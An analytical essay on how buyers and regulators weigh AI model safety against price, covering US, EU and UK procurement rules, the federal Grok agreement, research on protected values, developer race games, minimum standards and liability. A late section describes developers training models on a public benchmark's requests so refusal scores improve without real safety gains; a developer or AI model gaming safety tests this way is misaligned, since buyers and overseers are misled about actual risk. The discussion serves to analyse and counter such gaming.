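The White House budget office's April 2025 memo M-25-21 sets further conditions on agencies' "high-impact" uses of AI, roughly those in which the system's output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their likely impact, and monitor them afterwards. If a system doesn't meet these minimum practices, the agency must stop using it for that purpose unless a senior official grants a waiver. A companion memo, M-25-22, directs agencies to plan for these duties when they buy AI. An agency can therefore buy a model and later find that it isn't allowed to use it as planned, much like a team that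 checks its safety limit only at release.

When DoD buyers purchase information technology for certain national security systems, they must include one security item, supply chain risk, as an evaluation factor in comparing bids. An officer can therefore weigh the danger that an adversary might tamper with a product against its price.

### European and British rules

In the EU, the AI Act sets conditions for high-risk systems, such as those that public bodies use to decide who gets essential benefits. Once the relevant duties apply, the supplier will need to show risk management, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system that fails these requirements can't lawfully go on the market for that use, so it is excluded before buyers compare prices. The Act doesn't set a specific accuracy or refusal rate, and most general-purpose chatbots are high-risk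 only if somebody uses them for a purpose listed in the Act.

For everything else, the 2014 directive leaves the choice to the buyer. A public body can make a safety level part of the technical specification, which every bid must meet, or an award criterion with a published weight, or both. In *Montte* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a buyer may set a minimum score for the technical criteria and exclude bids below it before considering price. Such a minimum protects safety only if it applies to the safety score.

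Public buyers in the EU can also adopt model contract clauses for AI, which a procurement network supported by the European Commission updated in 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Both are voluntary, but their terms become conditions of the contract if a buyer includes them.

Under the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, a British public body awards a competitive contract to the "most advantageous tender", the bid that satisfies the body's requirements and best satisfies its award criteria. The Act doesn't specify whether an AI model's safety should be a requirement or an award criterion. The government's *AI Playbook* (2025) tells departments to use AI securely, keep meaningful human control and involve procurement staff from the start, but it leaves safety levels to them. Two departments could therefore buy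 the same chatbot, one after setting a strict limit on harmful answers and the other after giving safety five points out of 100 in its scoring.

### The Grok agreement

There appears to be no public record of a government tender from 2025 or 2026 that gave bidders points for their safety test results. The closest documented case is the US government's agreement to buy Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

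In September 2025, GSA (2025) announced that federal agencies could use Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for $0.42 per organisation until March 2027. The deal had the lowest price and longest term of any in GSA's government-wide discount programme at that point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies*. Grok had recently produced antisemitic answers, and critics had objected to any federal use of it.

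Before clearing Grok 4 for federal use, GSA's AI safety team examined it and Grok 3 and found Grok 4 suitable within the agency's guidelines, according to Particle News' *GSA clears xAI’s Grok 4 for federal use*, a summary of press coverage. Passing the test thus seems to have been a requirement. There is no sign that a better result would have given xAI an advantage, or that GSA compared the result with those of rival models.

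GSA also did not have to choose between suppliers, so individual agencies chose which model to use. FedScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were each charging agencies $1 a year, and that Microsoft, Meta and Google had agreed to charge less than a dollar. An agency that picked Grok over a $1 rival would save about a dollar over 18 months, so it would have almost no financial reason to accept a less safe model. That could change when the introductory prices end.

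GSA appears to have applied a stricter standard to USAi, its platform where federal employees can try out different models. When GSA announced the Grok agreement, USAi had models from all five of those competitors but none from xAI. The agency had told FedScoop earlier that a missing model "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination", and that it applied "uncompromising evaluation standards" to every provider. But The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said Grok was absent largely because of safety concerns. It was still missing months after the purchase, although officials had been told to put xAI's logo on the site.

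If those sources are right, the same agency found Grok safe enough to sell to every federal organisation but not safe enough for its own test platform. There may be a good explanation, such as different risks or different versions of the model, but it is hard to judge without the test scores and pass marks. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that Grok failed the administration's own standards because xAI had not demonstrated robust safety testing that the public could verify. On that view, vendors should have to provide publicly verifiable evidence of safety testing as well as pass an internal test.

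## Which safety properties should be exempt from trade-offs

Procurement rules mostly let buyers decide which safety properties are requirements, and therefore exempt from trade-offs, and which only earn points. The argument for exempting some properties is that some harms are irreversible or very large, some violate rights or the law, and some failures make everything else the model does worthless.

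### What each premise supports

Irreversible harm is worth paying more to avoid. A shop can refund customers whom its chatbot overcharged, but once a stranger has read a medical record, nobody can undo that. Gregory (2002) notes in *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions* that managers of environmental risks may choose a more expensive option because it leaves them freer to change course later. But they are still making a trade-off, and presumably would refuse if the price were high enough. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to give safety more weight, but doesn't by itself exempt a safety property from trade-offs.

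Even a very large harm can be traded off against cost and speed if the buyer can estimate the risk. Suppose a company worth $10 million would save $6,000 a month by using a model that has a 1% chance each month of causing an incident that bankrupts it. The expected loss is $100,000 a month, so an ordinary weighted sum is enough to rule out the model. But if the chance could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the expected monthly loss could be anywhere from $100,000 to $100, and the company can't tell whether it exceeds the savings. The company would do better to set a fixed requirement it can check, such as that the model can't move money without a person's approval.

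The premise about rights and law supports a limit more directly. A landlord who skips a legally required gas inspection can't defend himself by pointing to his low rent. Under any finite weight, a low enough rent would make up for the missed inspection. But some laws include cost in the duty itself, as when British employers have to reduce risks only as far as is reasonably practicable. People can also waive many of their rights. A patient may agree to share her record with a research tool, so the property to exempt would be no disclosure without consent. And the buyer still has to decide how small a chance of a violation is acceptable.

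The third premise concerns failures that make a model's other strengths useless. If a translation reverses the meaning of a contract clause, being fast and well written doesn't help. This supports multiplying scores, as Credo AI does, instead of adding them. Whether it also supports a limit depends on how far the damage spreads.

Suppose a model summarises insurance claims and saves $10 with each correct summary. If 2% of summaries are wrong and worthless, the average saving falls to $9.80, and a small discount would make up the difference. If each wrong summary also costs $300 to fix, the average falls to $3.80, which a larger discount could still offset. But if a single bad error would force the insurer to shut the service down, the other summaries lose their value too. At 10,000 summaries a month, even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 gives a 63% chance of at least one such error each month.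 The premise requires a limit only in this last case, and the limit has to be very strict.

None of this supports always putting safety first. A buyer who accepts all three premises can set safety limits where the premises apply and still choose on price between two models that are well within those limits.

### The case against exemptions

Decision analysts object that exemptions don't account for how much safety is gained and at what cost. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) identifies 12 errors that people frequently make when setting trade-off rates. Nearly everyone would agree that safety matters more than cost, but that statement doesn't give a rate, and hardly anyone would pay $1 million to lower a model's attack success rate from 2.0% to 1.9%.

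People also easily fall into ranking objectives without specifying amounts. Gregory observes that people facing unfamiliar choices tend to rank the options on a single dimension, which at first is often one that recent news has made prominent. A company choosing a model soon after a well-publicised data leak might therefore exempt privacy from trade-offs and hardly think about fraud.

Another objection is that a buyer who sets minimum requirements before knowing the alternatives may rule out a much better option that narrowly misses one. Expert Choice's *Screening* (2019), a help page for decision software, gives the example of a buyer who excludes anything over $100 and so never considers a far better option at $101. Similarly, a buyer who caps the attack success rate at 5% would reject a model at 5.1% that costs $1 and pay $20 for one at 4.9%.

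A limit set after seeing the scores can be biased, so it is better to derive it from the harm before looking at any bids. This works well for legal duties, because what the law forbids doesn't depend on which other models are for sale. It works less well for a round number like 5%. A buyer who can't explain why 5.1% is unacceptable should probably have given the property a weight instead of a limit.

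Critics also argue that every choice implies a price for safety. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, write that "shadow pricing is inevitable" once the stakes are high, because people can't spend without limit on every cause they hold sacred. If a bank calls customer privacy non-negotiable but turns down a $100,000 security test that it expects to prevent one leak, it has in effect valued preventing that leak at less than $100,000.

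The argument that refusing a trade-off implies a price proves less than it seems to about choosing a model. By the same reasoning, a judge who refuses a $1 million bribe has an implied price above $1 million, but his refusal doesn't show that he would accept a larger bribe. The argument is much stronger when applied to spending on precautions, because there is always another test to run and the budget is limited. A buyer that never lets a discount excuse a failed requirement still has to decide how much to spend on checking that requirement.

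Absolute values also cause problems for group decisions. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) point out that if one person in a survey gives a forest infinite value, the average is infinite whatever everyone else answers. If two people hold absolute values that conflict, no decision is possible. A hospital committee could be unable to decide if its privacy officer insisted that a model must never reveal a record without authorisation, and its emergency doctor insisted that the model must never withhold one from a doctor who needs it.

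Finally, if a safe model is expensive, users may turn to a less safe one. Suppose a company's limit leaves only model A from the earlier examples, which carries out 2% of harmful requests. A is expensive, so the company rations access, and some employees turn to a free chatbot that carries out 30%. If harmful requests are spread evenly among employees and more than one request in seven goes to the free chatbot, the overall rate is higher than the 6% the company would have had by giving everyone model B. The company therefore has to count the use of unapproved models when it judges the limit. It could keep the limit and pay for wider access, or block the free chatbot.

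### What happens to absolute values under pressure

Psychologists call a value protected if people say they would not trade it for anything, especially money. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) proposes that such values express absolute rules about actions rather than consequences. Someone with a rule against destroying forests may therefore think destroying a small forest is as wrong as destroying a large one, and may feel more responsible for her own actions than for other people's.

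People can react angrily when somebody else even considers such a trade. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked 228 participants to judge a hospital director. In one version, the director could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy, or on equipment and salaries. In another, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only available liver. The researchers call a choice between a life and money a taboo trade-off, and a choice between two lives a tragic one.

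On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage was highest, at 5.71, when Robert thought for a long time and then kept the money. It was 1.51 when he saved Johnny immediately and 3.43 when he saved him after long thought, although the boy lived either way. Deliberation had the opposite effect in the tragic version, where outrage averaged 4.37 after a quick decision and 3.18 after a slow one. Tetlock and colleagues explain the taboo result by saying that "to compare is to destroy", meaning that weighing a child's life against money already seems to betray it.

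However, outrage is weak evidence that a trade is wrong, because it varies with people's politics and with how the trade is described. In a separate experiment with student activists, buying and selling things such as votes and body organs offended liberals, conservatives and socialists but barely annoyed libertarians. There were only 12 libertarians, so the size of the gap is uncertain. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. If Robert had said that the $1 million would buy equipment to save other children, he would probably have faced less anger. That explanation could be honest or just an excuse, depending on what he then bought.

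Baron and Leshner tested how absolute protected values are by varying the chance of harm. They asked 49 people to imagine they were regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from occasional stomach aches to deaths and extinctions, and the possible benefits ranged from cheaper wheat to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. Baron and Leshner counted participants as having a protected value if they said the wheat was acceptable only if it caused no harm, or was unacceptable even if it caused none. The table gives the share of cases in which participants approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

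| Chance of harm | Without a protected value | With a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People who had ruled out any harm still approved the wheat in 43% of cases when the harm was very unlikely. They may have treated 1 in 10 million as zero, so the researchers ran another experiment that also varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125. Participants with protected values were more willing to accept small amounts than large ones, although the amount wouldn't matter if those values were truly absolute. They accepted a 1 in 10 million chance of a single occurrence more than half the time.

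Asking for counterexamples had a smaller effect. In one experiment, students judged 13 actions, such as dumping factory waste in a river, and called an average of 57% of them unacceptable whatever the benefits. They could think of an exception for about half of these, but changed their answer for only about one in ten. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held".

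That conclusion fits some of the results better than others. Even when the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, participants with protected values rejected the wheat in most cases. Those who accepted it conceded that a tiny chance of harm can be worth taking, but didn't show that they would accept a large risk for a modest saving. Their answers count against a ban on all risk, but are compatible with setting a strict limit on risk or giving safety a very heavy weight.

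It is harder to say what these experiments show about whether safety rules are justified. Buyers who abandon a safety rule for a discount haven't shown that the rule doesn't matter, just as people who break a promise for money haven't shown that promises don't matter. The wheat experiment is more relevant because its participants had nothing to gain and gave their considered judgement. Even so, a survey can show only that people overstated their rule. Whether they should have a rule depends on whether the harm is irreversible, violates somebody's rights or ruins everything else.

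People may also refuse to make trade-offs because they object to who is doing the weighing. Gregory describes a plan to clean up Tillamook Bay in Oregon, where many residents at first refused to consider trade-offs. Most agreed to take part after the organisers gave them a workbook showing how each plan would affect the things they cared about. Several said that what they had originally described as an unwillingness to make trade-offs was a refusal to join a process that ignored their concerns. A privacy officer who won't "put a number on privacy" might object less if she could help choose the number.

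People who accept trade-offs in principle can still have a good reason for a rule without exceptions. Baron and Leshner summarise an argument from utilitarian philosophers, who judge actions by their consequences. If justified exceptions are rare and people are bad at recognising them, following the rule every time does less harm than judging each case. Their example is terrorism, since most terrorists believe they are serving a greater good and nearly all have been wrong. Participants chose this reason for only 9% of the actions they judged. But it applies to a purchasing manager under pressure to cut costs, who will hear that a discount justifies an exception more often than that is true.

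Fixed rules also save effort. In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner propose that treating a value as sacred can make a decision easier because it rules out some options. But according to *The Cost of Conviction*, the abstract of a talk on sacred values, thinking in terms of such values rather than outcomes makes people less willing to compromise and more prone to outrage. That is a reason to keep the list of exempt properties short.

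### A model that leaks one patient record in 10,000 requests

With this model, a hospital group whose assistant handles 50,000 requests a month would leak five records a month, or 60 a year. A rival model that leaks one record in 100,000 requests and costs $3,000 more a month would prevent 54 of those leaks a year for $36,000, or about $667 each. If the group chose by weighted sum and valued preventing a leak at less than $667, it would keep the leakier model.

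The objection to trading patients' privacy for savings is that it violates their rights. The hospital would keep the $36,000, but the patients whose records it exposed never agreed to the exchange. A leak also can't be undone, though it rarely destroys the value of the assistant's other work.

A limit of zero leaks would be too strict, because it would exclude the rival as well, and perhaps the human staff, who sometimes send letters to the wrong address. The hospital can more practically require that the assistant only ever receive the record of the patient it is dealing with, so that it has no other record to reveal. Engineers can inspect that arrangement directly, whereas showing that a model leaks less than once in 10,000 requests would take about 30,000 test requests without a leak. The hospital should not waive this access requirement for any discount. It can then weigh the remaining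 risk heavily against cost, as long as it stays within the law.

### A brainstorming tool that is sometimes rude

The argument for exemption fails on every premise for rude replies in a brainstorming session. An apology usually repairs the harm, users have no legal right to politeness in that setting, and the other replies are still useful. If a politer model would spare a marketing team 200 rude replies a month for an extra $400, the team can decide whether avoiding each one is worth $2.

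This would change if the tool produced racist abuse that amounted to unlawful harassment at work. A leaderboard might count both rudeness and such abuse as "toxic content", but only the abuse would call for a limit. Exempting the whole category from trade-offs would force the team to pay almost any price to avoid rudeness, while weighing the whole category against price would let the team accept harassment in exchange for a discount.

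### A model that would help a novice make a biological weapon

This model might be excellent at everything else, so the third premise doesn't apply. The case for a limit is that the harm would be large and permanent, and nearly all of it would fall on people who had no part in the purchase.

Suppose the model saves a company $100,000 a year, and the company puts the cost of a biological attack at $10 billion. The saving is worth taking only if using the model adds less than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. Nobody can measure an increase that small, so a weighted sum gives the company no usable answer. But expert testers can check whether the model gives a novice help that works, and the company can reject the model after one confirmed failure. If the rejection is a mistake, the company loses one option from a long list of products.

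An accounting firm with ten trusted employees probably adds almost no risk by using such a model, and the limit matters far more when strangers can send requests. But the firm would have to be sure that nobody outside could ever reach the model, and it loses little by choosing another one. A vaccine laboratory has a stronger case for an exception because its legitimate questions can look dangerous. It could get access through a separate arrangement for vetted users, so other buyers wouldn't have to judge who deserves an exception.

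The limit should cover only help beyond what a novice could easily find elsewhere. Otherwise, a model that recites a school biology textbook would fail. The limit should also require that the help works, because a weak model that agrees to the request and then produces nonsense hasn't brought anyone closer to a weapon, even though its refusal record is poor.

### An emergency advice line

On an emergency line, a model can injure callers by giving dangerous advice, refusing to advise them or answering too slowly. The table compares two invented models over 10,000 urgent calls, assuming that half of dangerous answers and one in 50 refusals lead to a serious injury.

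| | Cautious model | Quick model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 10 | 30 |
| Refusals to advise | 1,500 | 200 |
| Injuries from dangerous answers | 5 | 15 |
| Injuries from refusals | 30 | 4 |
| Injuries from slow replies | 6 | 1 |
| Total injuries | 41 | 20 |

A safety score that counted only dangerous answers would rank the cautious model first, although about twice as many callers are injured with it as with the quick model. A limit of 20 dangerous answers per 10,000 calls would be worse, because it would exclude the quick model altogether. Response time belongs in the safety score here because delays injure people. If the buyer lists it separately as a convenience, a low price could offset those delays in the overall comparison.

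Buyers may find this hard to accept, because people tend to judge harmful actions more severely than harmful failures to act. In *Protected values and omission bias*, Ritov and Baron (1999) found that this bias is stronger in people with protected values. To measure it, Baron and Leshner asked participants questions such as how many children a vaccine could kill before they would refuse to start a programme that prevented 1,000 deaths. Across eight such questions, participants would on average act only if the action caused no more than about half the harm it prevented. Those with more protected values tended to tolerate less harm, with a correlation of −0.35. A buyer who thinks this way could reject the quick model because its advice causes 15 injuries, and overlook the 30 that happen because the cautious model gives no advice.

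All the arguments for exempting safety apply equally to injuries from delay and injuries from bad advice. A death from either is irreversible, so the buyer can't choose between the two models by declaring safety non-negotiable. In Tetlock and colleagues' terms, the choice is a tragic trade-off rather than a taboo one, and it requires counting the injuries from each model. The limit should apply to total injuries, with a separate check that no group of callers, such as those who speak little English, does much worse than the rest.

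Even price can affect safety on such a line. If the budget is fixed and a model costs twice as much per call, the service may answer fewer calls, and people who can't get through receive no advice.

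## Harm to third parties and developers' incentives

A buyer can weigh safety correctly for its own purposes and still give it too little weight overall, because the buyer pays for the model and waits for its answers, while other people bear part of the harm. If a company's chatbot helps a fraudster, the victims lose their savings and the company may never hear about it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

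In the weighted-sum example, model B carries out 6% of harmful requests and model C carries out 30%. B costs $6 more per million tokens, including $3 for its extra second of waiting. Suppose each percentage point causes $0.40 of harm per million tokens, of which the buyer bears $0.10 and outsiders bear $0.30. Switching from C to B would save the buyer $2.40 in harm but cost $6, so the buyer keeps C. The switch would prevent $9.60 of harm in total, so it would be worth the cost if everyone's losses counted. A buyer who did count them would choose B and end up $3.60 worse off than a competitor who kept C.

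### Small risks across many buyers

Suppose 100,000 companies each accept a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a grave accident. Each company could expect one accident in 100,000 years and might reasonably ignore the risk. But the chance that at least one of them has an accident in a given year is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%

This assumes that the accidents are independent. If all the companies use the same model, one flaw could cause many accidents in one year, followed by years with none. The chance of at least one accident in a given year would then be lower, but the average would still be one a year.

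Suppose 100,000 companies each run a 1 in 100,000 risk every year of an accident that does $50 million of harm, of which the company responsible bears $10 million. A model that removes the risk costs $300 a year more but saves each company an average of only $100 a year, so none of them buys it. Together they save $30 million a year on models and lose an average of $10 million a year to accidents, while other people lose an average of $40 million.

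To bring the overall chance down to 1% a year, each company would have to accept a risk of no more than about 1 in 10 million. A company can't work out that limit from its own records, because it depends on how many others are taking the same risk.

### A game between two developers

Developers decide how safe the available models are, and competition can push them to skimp on safety. The table shows one developer's profit in a simple game, depending on what its only rival does.

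| | Rival invests in safety | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in safety | 3 | 1 |
| Cut corners | 5 | 2 |

If the rival invests, cutting corners earns 5 instead of 3. If the rival cuts corners, doing the same earns 2 instead of 1. Cutting corners is therefore the dominant choice, because it earns more whatever the rival does. Both developers cut corners and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had invested. Their models also harm outsiders, but that harm doesn't reduce either developer's profit.

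A required minimum level of safety removes the option of cutting corners, so both developers invest and earn 3. Each is better off under the rule, as long as it also binds its rival. The government has to enforce the rule with an expected penalty of more than 2, because a developer gains 2 if it alone cuts corners. If inspectors catch one offender in four, the fine has to be more than 8.

Buyers could have the same effect by favouring the safer model. Suppose that when only one developer cuts corners, this preference moves some of that developer's profit to the careful one.

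| Profit moved | Result |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Both cut corners |
| Between 1 and 2 | One cuts corners and the other invests |
| More than 2 | Both invest |

If buyers move 1.5, for example, the corner-cutter earns 3.5 and the careful developer earns 2.5. Neither gains by switching, since the corner-cutter would get 3 and the careful developer would get 2. For buyers' weights to make both developers invest, buyers must move more than 2, which is over 40% of what the corner-cutter would otherwise earn. Buyers who count only their own losses may not care enough to move that much, and the purchases described earlier don't show how much they would move.

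The game assumes that the developers are equally placed and choose once, at the same time, between only two levels of safety. The profits are invented, and different ones could change the result. If the only developer to cut corners earned 2.5 instead of 5, a developer whose rival invested in safety would do best to invest too.

Repeating the game can also help. Suppose each developer invests until the other cuts corners, and then cuts corners for good. The first to cut corners gains 2 immediately but loses 1 in every later round, so investing is better if the developers expect more than two further rounds. This works only if each can tell when the other has cut corners.

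### Models of an AI race

In the game, only outsiders suffer the harm. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead study two firms that would both stop earning profits after a disaster. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its models while safety research advances at a steady pace. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety.

If the risk is low, the only stable outcome of the main kind studied is for both firms to race. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can be stable, and at high risk only restraint is. Restraint is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that when the risk is high relative to profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. Neither result gives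 much reason to expect restraint over fraud or harassment, which can hurt many people without threatening a developer's survival.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three leading developers who each bear only part of the risk that their speed creates. They race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research would extend the time to 69 months and cut the chance to about 6%. If only one developer slows down that much, its rivals slow down only partly, and the reduction in risk is 27% of what the shared limit would achieve.

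The 75% is an assumption from a published scenario, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. When Gan assumes 25% instead, the common rule still lowers the risk, to about 4%.

In the model, developers can also partly undo a minimum requirement that covers only one attribute. In the main scenario, they spend 5% of their computing power on safety. If a rule raises this to 25%, they also increase the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to about 54%. With the same safety spending and a common limit on capability research, it falls to about 4%.

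In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. But the model leaves out revenue from customers, so it can't show whether buyers who favoured safer AI would slow the race.

There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one, but raised that player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the same race and notes that the unsafe choice always had the higher payoff within a round.

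Participants often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk was 90%. The researchers expected them to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. In exploratory analyses of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so, and falling behind also seemed to encourage it. A new experiment is needed to confirm these patterns. The setbacks affected only the players themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how people treat risks to outsiders.

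### What minimum standards do to a market

The economic case for minimum quality standards predates AI models and starts with buyers who can't judge quality. Suppose a safe model costs $9 to provide and is worth $12 to a buyer, while an unsafe one costs $2 and is worth $4. If half the models are safe and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most the average value of $8. Developers of safe models can't cover their costs, so they leave the market and only unsafe models remain. If a standard excludes unsafe models, buyers will pay up to $12, which is enough to cover the cost of a safe one.

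In 1979 the economist Hayne Leland showed that this kind of deterioration is a general phenomenon, and that minimum standards improve welfare in some markets but not all. He also warned that an industry that writes its own standard is likely to set it too high. A high standard can protect existing firms from cheaper competitors. But an industry could also set the standard too low when most of the harm falls on outsiders rather than its own members. Michael Metzger later re-examined Leland's argument in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission and concluded that buyers' ignorance isn't enough by itself to justify a standard.

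Ronnen (1991) showed in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* that a standard can also improve products that already meet it. Suppose one developer sells a model that carries out 2% of harmful requests and another sells a cheap one that carries out 30%. A 10% limit forces the second developer to improve, which makes the two models more alike and increases price competition. The first developer may then lower its rate to 1% to stand out again. Ronnen found that this effect strengthens the case for standards where quality benefits people other than the buyer, as with safety products.

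The effect depends on buyers being willing to pay for better quality, because a developer gains nothing by standing out on safety if its customers choose only on price. It also depends on how firms compete. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that a mild standard lowers total welfare when firms compete on how much they produce instead of on price. AI developers have cut prices to win customers, so their market looks more like Ronnen's, but a shortage of computing capacity could make it more like Valletti's.

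The effect of a safety standard also depends on who has to meet it. Many AI products involve two firms, a developer that trains a general model and a specialist that adapts it for customers such as hospitals. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak minimum safety standard for the specialist alone can make the finished product less safe.

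The following figures are invented, but they fit the simplest version of their model. Each level of safety in the finished product brings in $4 million, which the firms share equally. A firm that adds n levels pays n² million dollars.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | $3.00m | $3.00m |
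| Specialist must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | $3.20m | $0.64m |
| Developer must reach 1.1 and specialist 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | $3.19m | $3.19m |

Under the second rule, the developer stops investing because the specialist has to reach 1.6 anyway. Safety falls, even though the product exceeded the minimum before the rule. Under the third rule, each firm can rely on the other to do its part, so safety and both firms' profits rise. A government that sets a minimum only for hospitals' chatbots, and not for the models they are built on, could therefore make the chatbots less safe than before.

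### Improving the score instead of the model

Once buyers or regulators act on a published score, developers have a reason to improve it by the cheapest means. Anyone can read the requests in a public test such as HarmBench, so a developer can train a model to refuse those specific requests.

| Spending | Rate on the published test | Rate on other harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the test's own requests | 2% | 9% |
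| Broader safety work | 6% | 6% |

Buyers who value a point at $0.32 per million tokens would pay $2.56 more per million tokens for the first option, training on the test, and only $1.28 more for the second, although the second makes the model much safer in use. Doubling the weight they put on safety would double the advantage of training on the test.

A minimum standard has the same problem if it relies on the same test. In the two-developer game, suppose a corner-cutter can pay 0.5 to make its score look as good as a careful developer's, so that it passes the test and buyers have no reason to move any profit away from it. Cutting corners then earns 4.5 against a careful rival and 1.5 against another corner-cutter, so it remains the dominant choice. A limit also makes the temptation to game the test strongest for developers who narrowly miss it. If the limit is 5%, a developer at 5.1% could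 win back every customer by training on a handful of requests.

Reputation gives developers some reason not to cut safety. Carl Shapiro found that when buyers can't observe quality before they buy, sellers can gain by cutting it until buyers notice. Good products therefore have to sell for more than they cost to make, so that sellers have profits to lose if they cut quality. But buyers often don't learn about harm to strangers, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that customers struggle to evaluate AI safety at all.

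Testers can make score-chasing harder by keeping some test requests secret, replacing them often, and comparing scores with incidents after release. Independent auditors could run those checks. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House task force has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Audits will help only if auditors can test the model in ways the developer hasn't prepared for.

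### Liability as an alternative

Some people would prefer to make developers pay for the harm and leave buyers free to compare prices. If developers had to compensate outsiders at $0.30 per point in the first example, C's price would rise from $1 to $10 and B's from $4 to $5.80. B would then be the better deal even after the buyer added $3 for its extra second. The buyer could reach the right answer with a weighted comparison, without changing the weights.

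Insurance can do the same for rare accidents. If each of the 100,000 companies were liable for the full $50 million, the risk would cost an insurer $500 a year per company. A company would pay $300 more for the safer model if that let it avoid the premium.

This is a strong reply when victims can identify who harmed them and the company can afford to pay. If only half the victims can prove their case, the price leaves out half the harm to third parties. A developer worth $1 billion can't pay for a $10 billion disaster, so liability gives it little reason to worry about the remaining $9 billion. Compensation also comes after the harm, so it can't help someone who has died.

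*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly predicts that competition will encourage considerable spending on safety for many kinds of accident, but argues that leading AI companies neglect research on possible catastrophes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* presents the drug industry as one that rarely competes by cutting safety, but that industry faces both liability and strict approval rules, so its record doesn't show that liability alone would be enough.

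From 9 December 2026, EU rules treat software, including AI systems, as a product, so its manufacturer can be liable for damage caused by a defect even if it was not careless. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, explains that faulty updates and missing security updates can also count as defects while the manufacturer still controls the software. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent its version of the law to parliament. It is less clear whether a model is legally defective if it helps a criminal, the kind of harm that an attack success rate measures.

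The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October 2026 for new rules that would make AI companies liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

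In the United States, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough. Courts have also had few chances to decide whether the developer or the company using the model should pay for harm to third parties. Until courts decide, neither can include a reliable estimate of that cost in its prices.

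Several proposals would settle part of this:

- A draft from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports.
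- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from December 2026, combines liability for harm to third parties with a regulator that could block dangerous models.

None of these was law in early December. Hashim and colleagues describe two other bills, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, that would also let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR, which would require approval before release, comes closest to a minimum standard. California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on advanced AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer could meet those requirements and still sell a model with a high attack success rate.

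### Small suppliers and outdated tests

Minimum standards can reduce competition. Suppose that proving compliance costs $2 million a year. A developer that sells 10 trillion tokens a month can recover this by raising its price by less than two cents per million tokens, but one that sells 100 billion would have to raise its price by $1.67. The standard could drive out the smaller developer even if its model is safer, and the remaining firms could then raise their prices.

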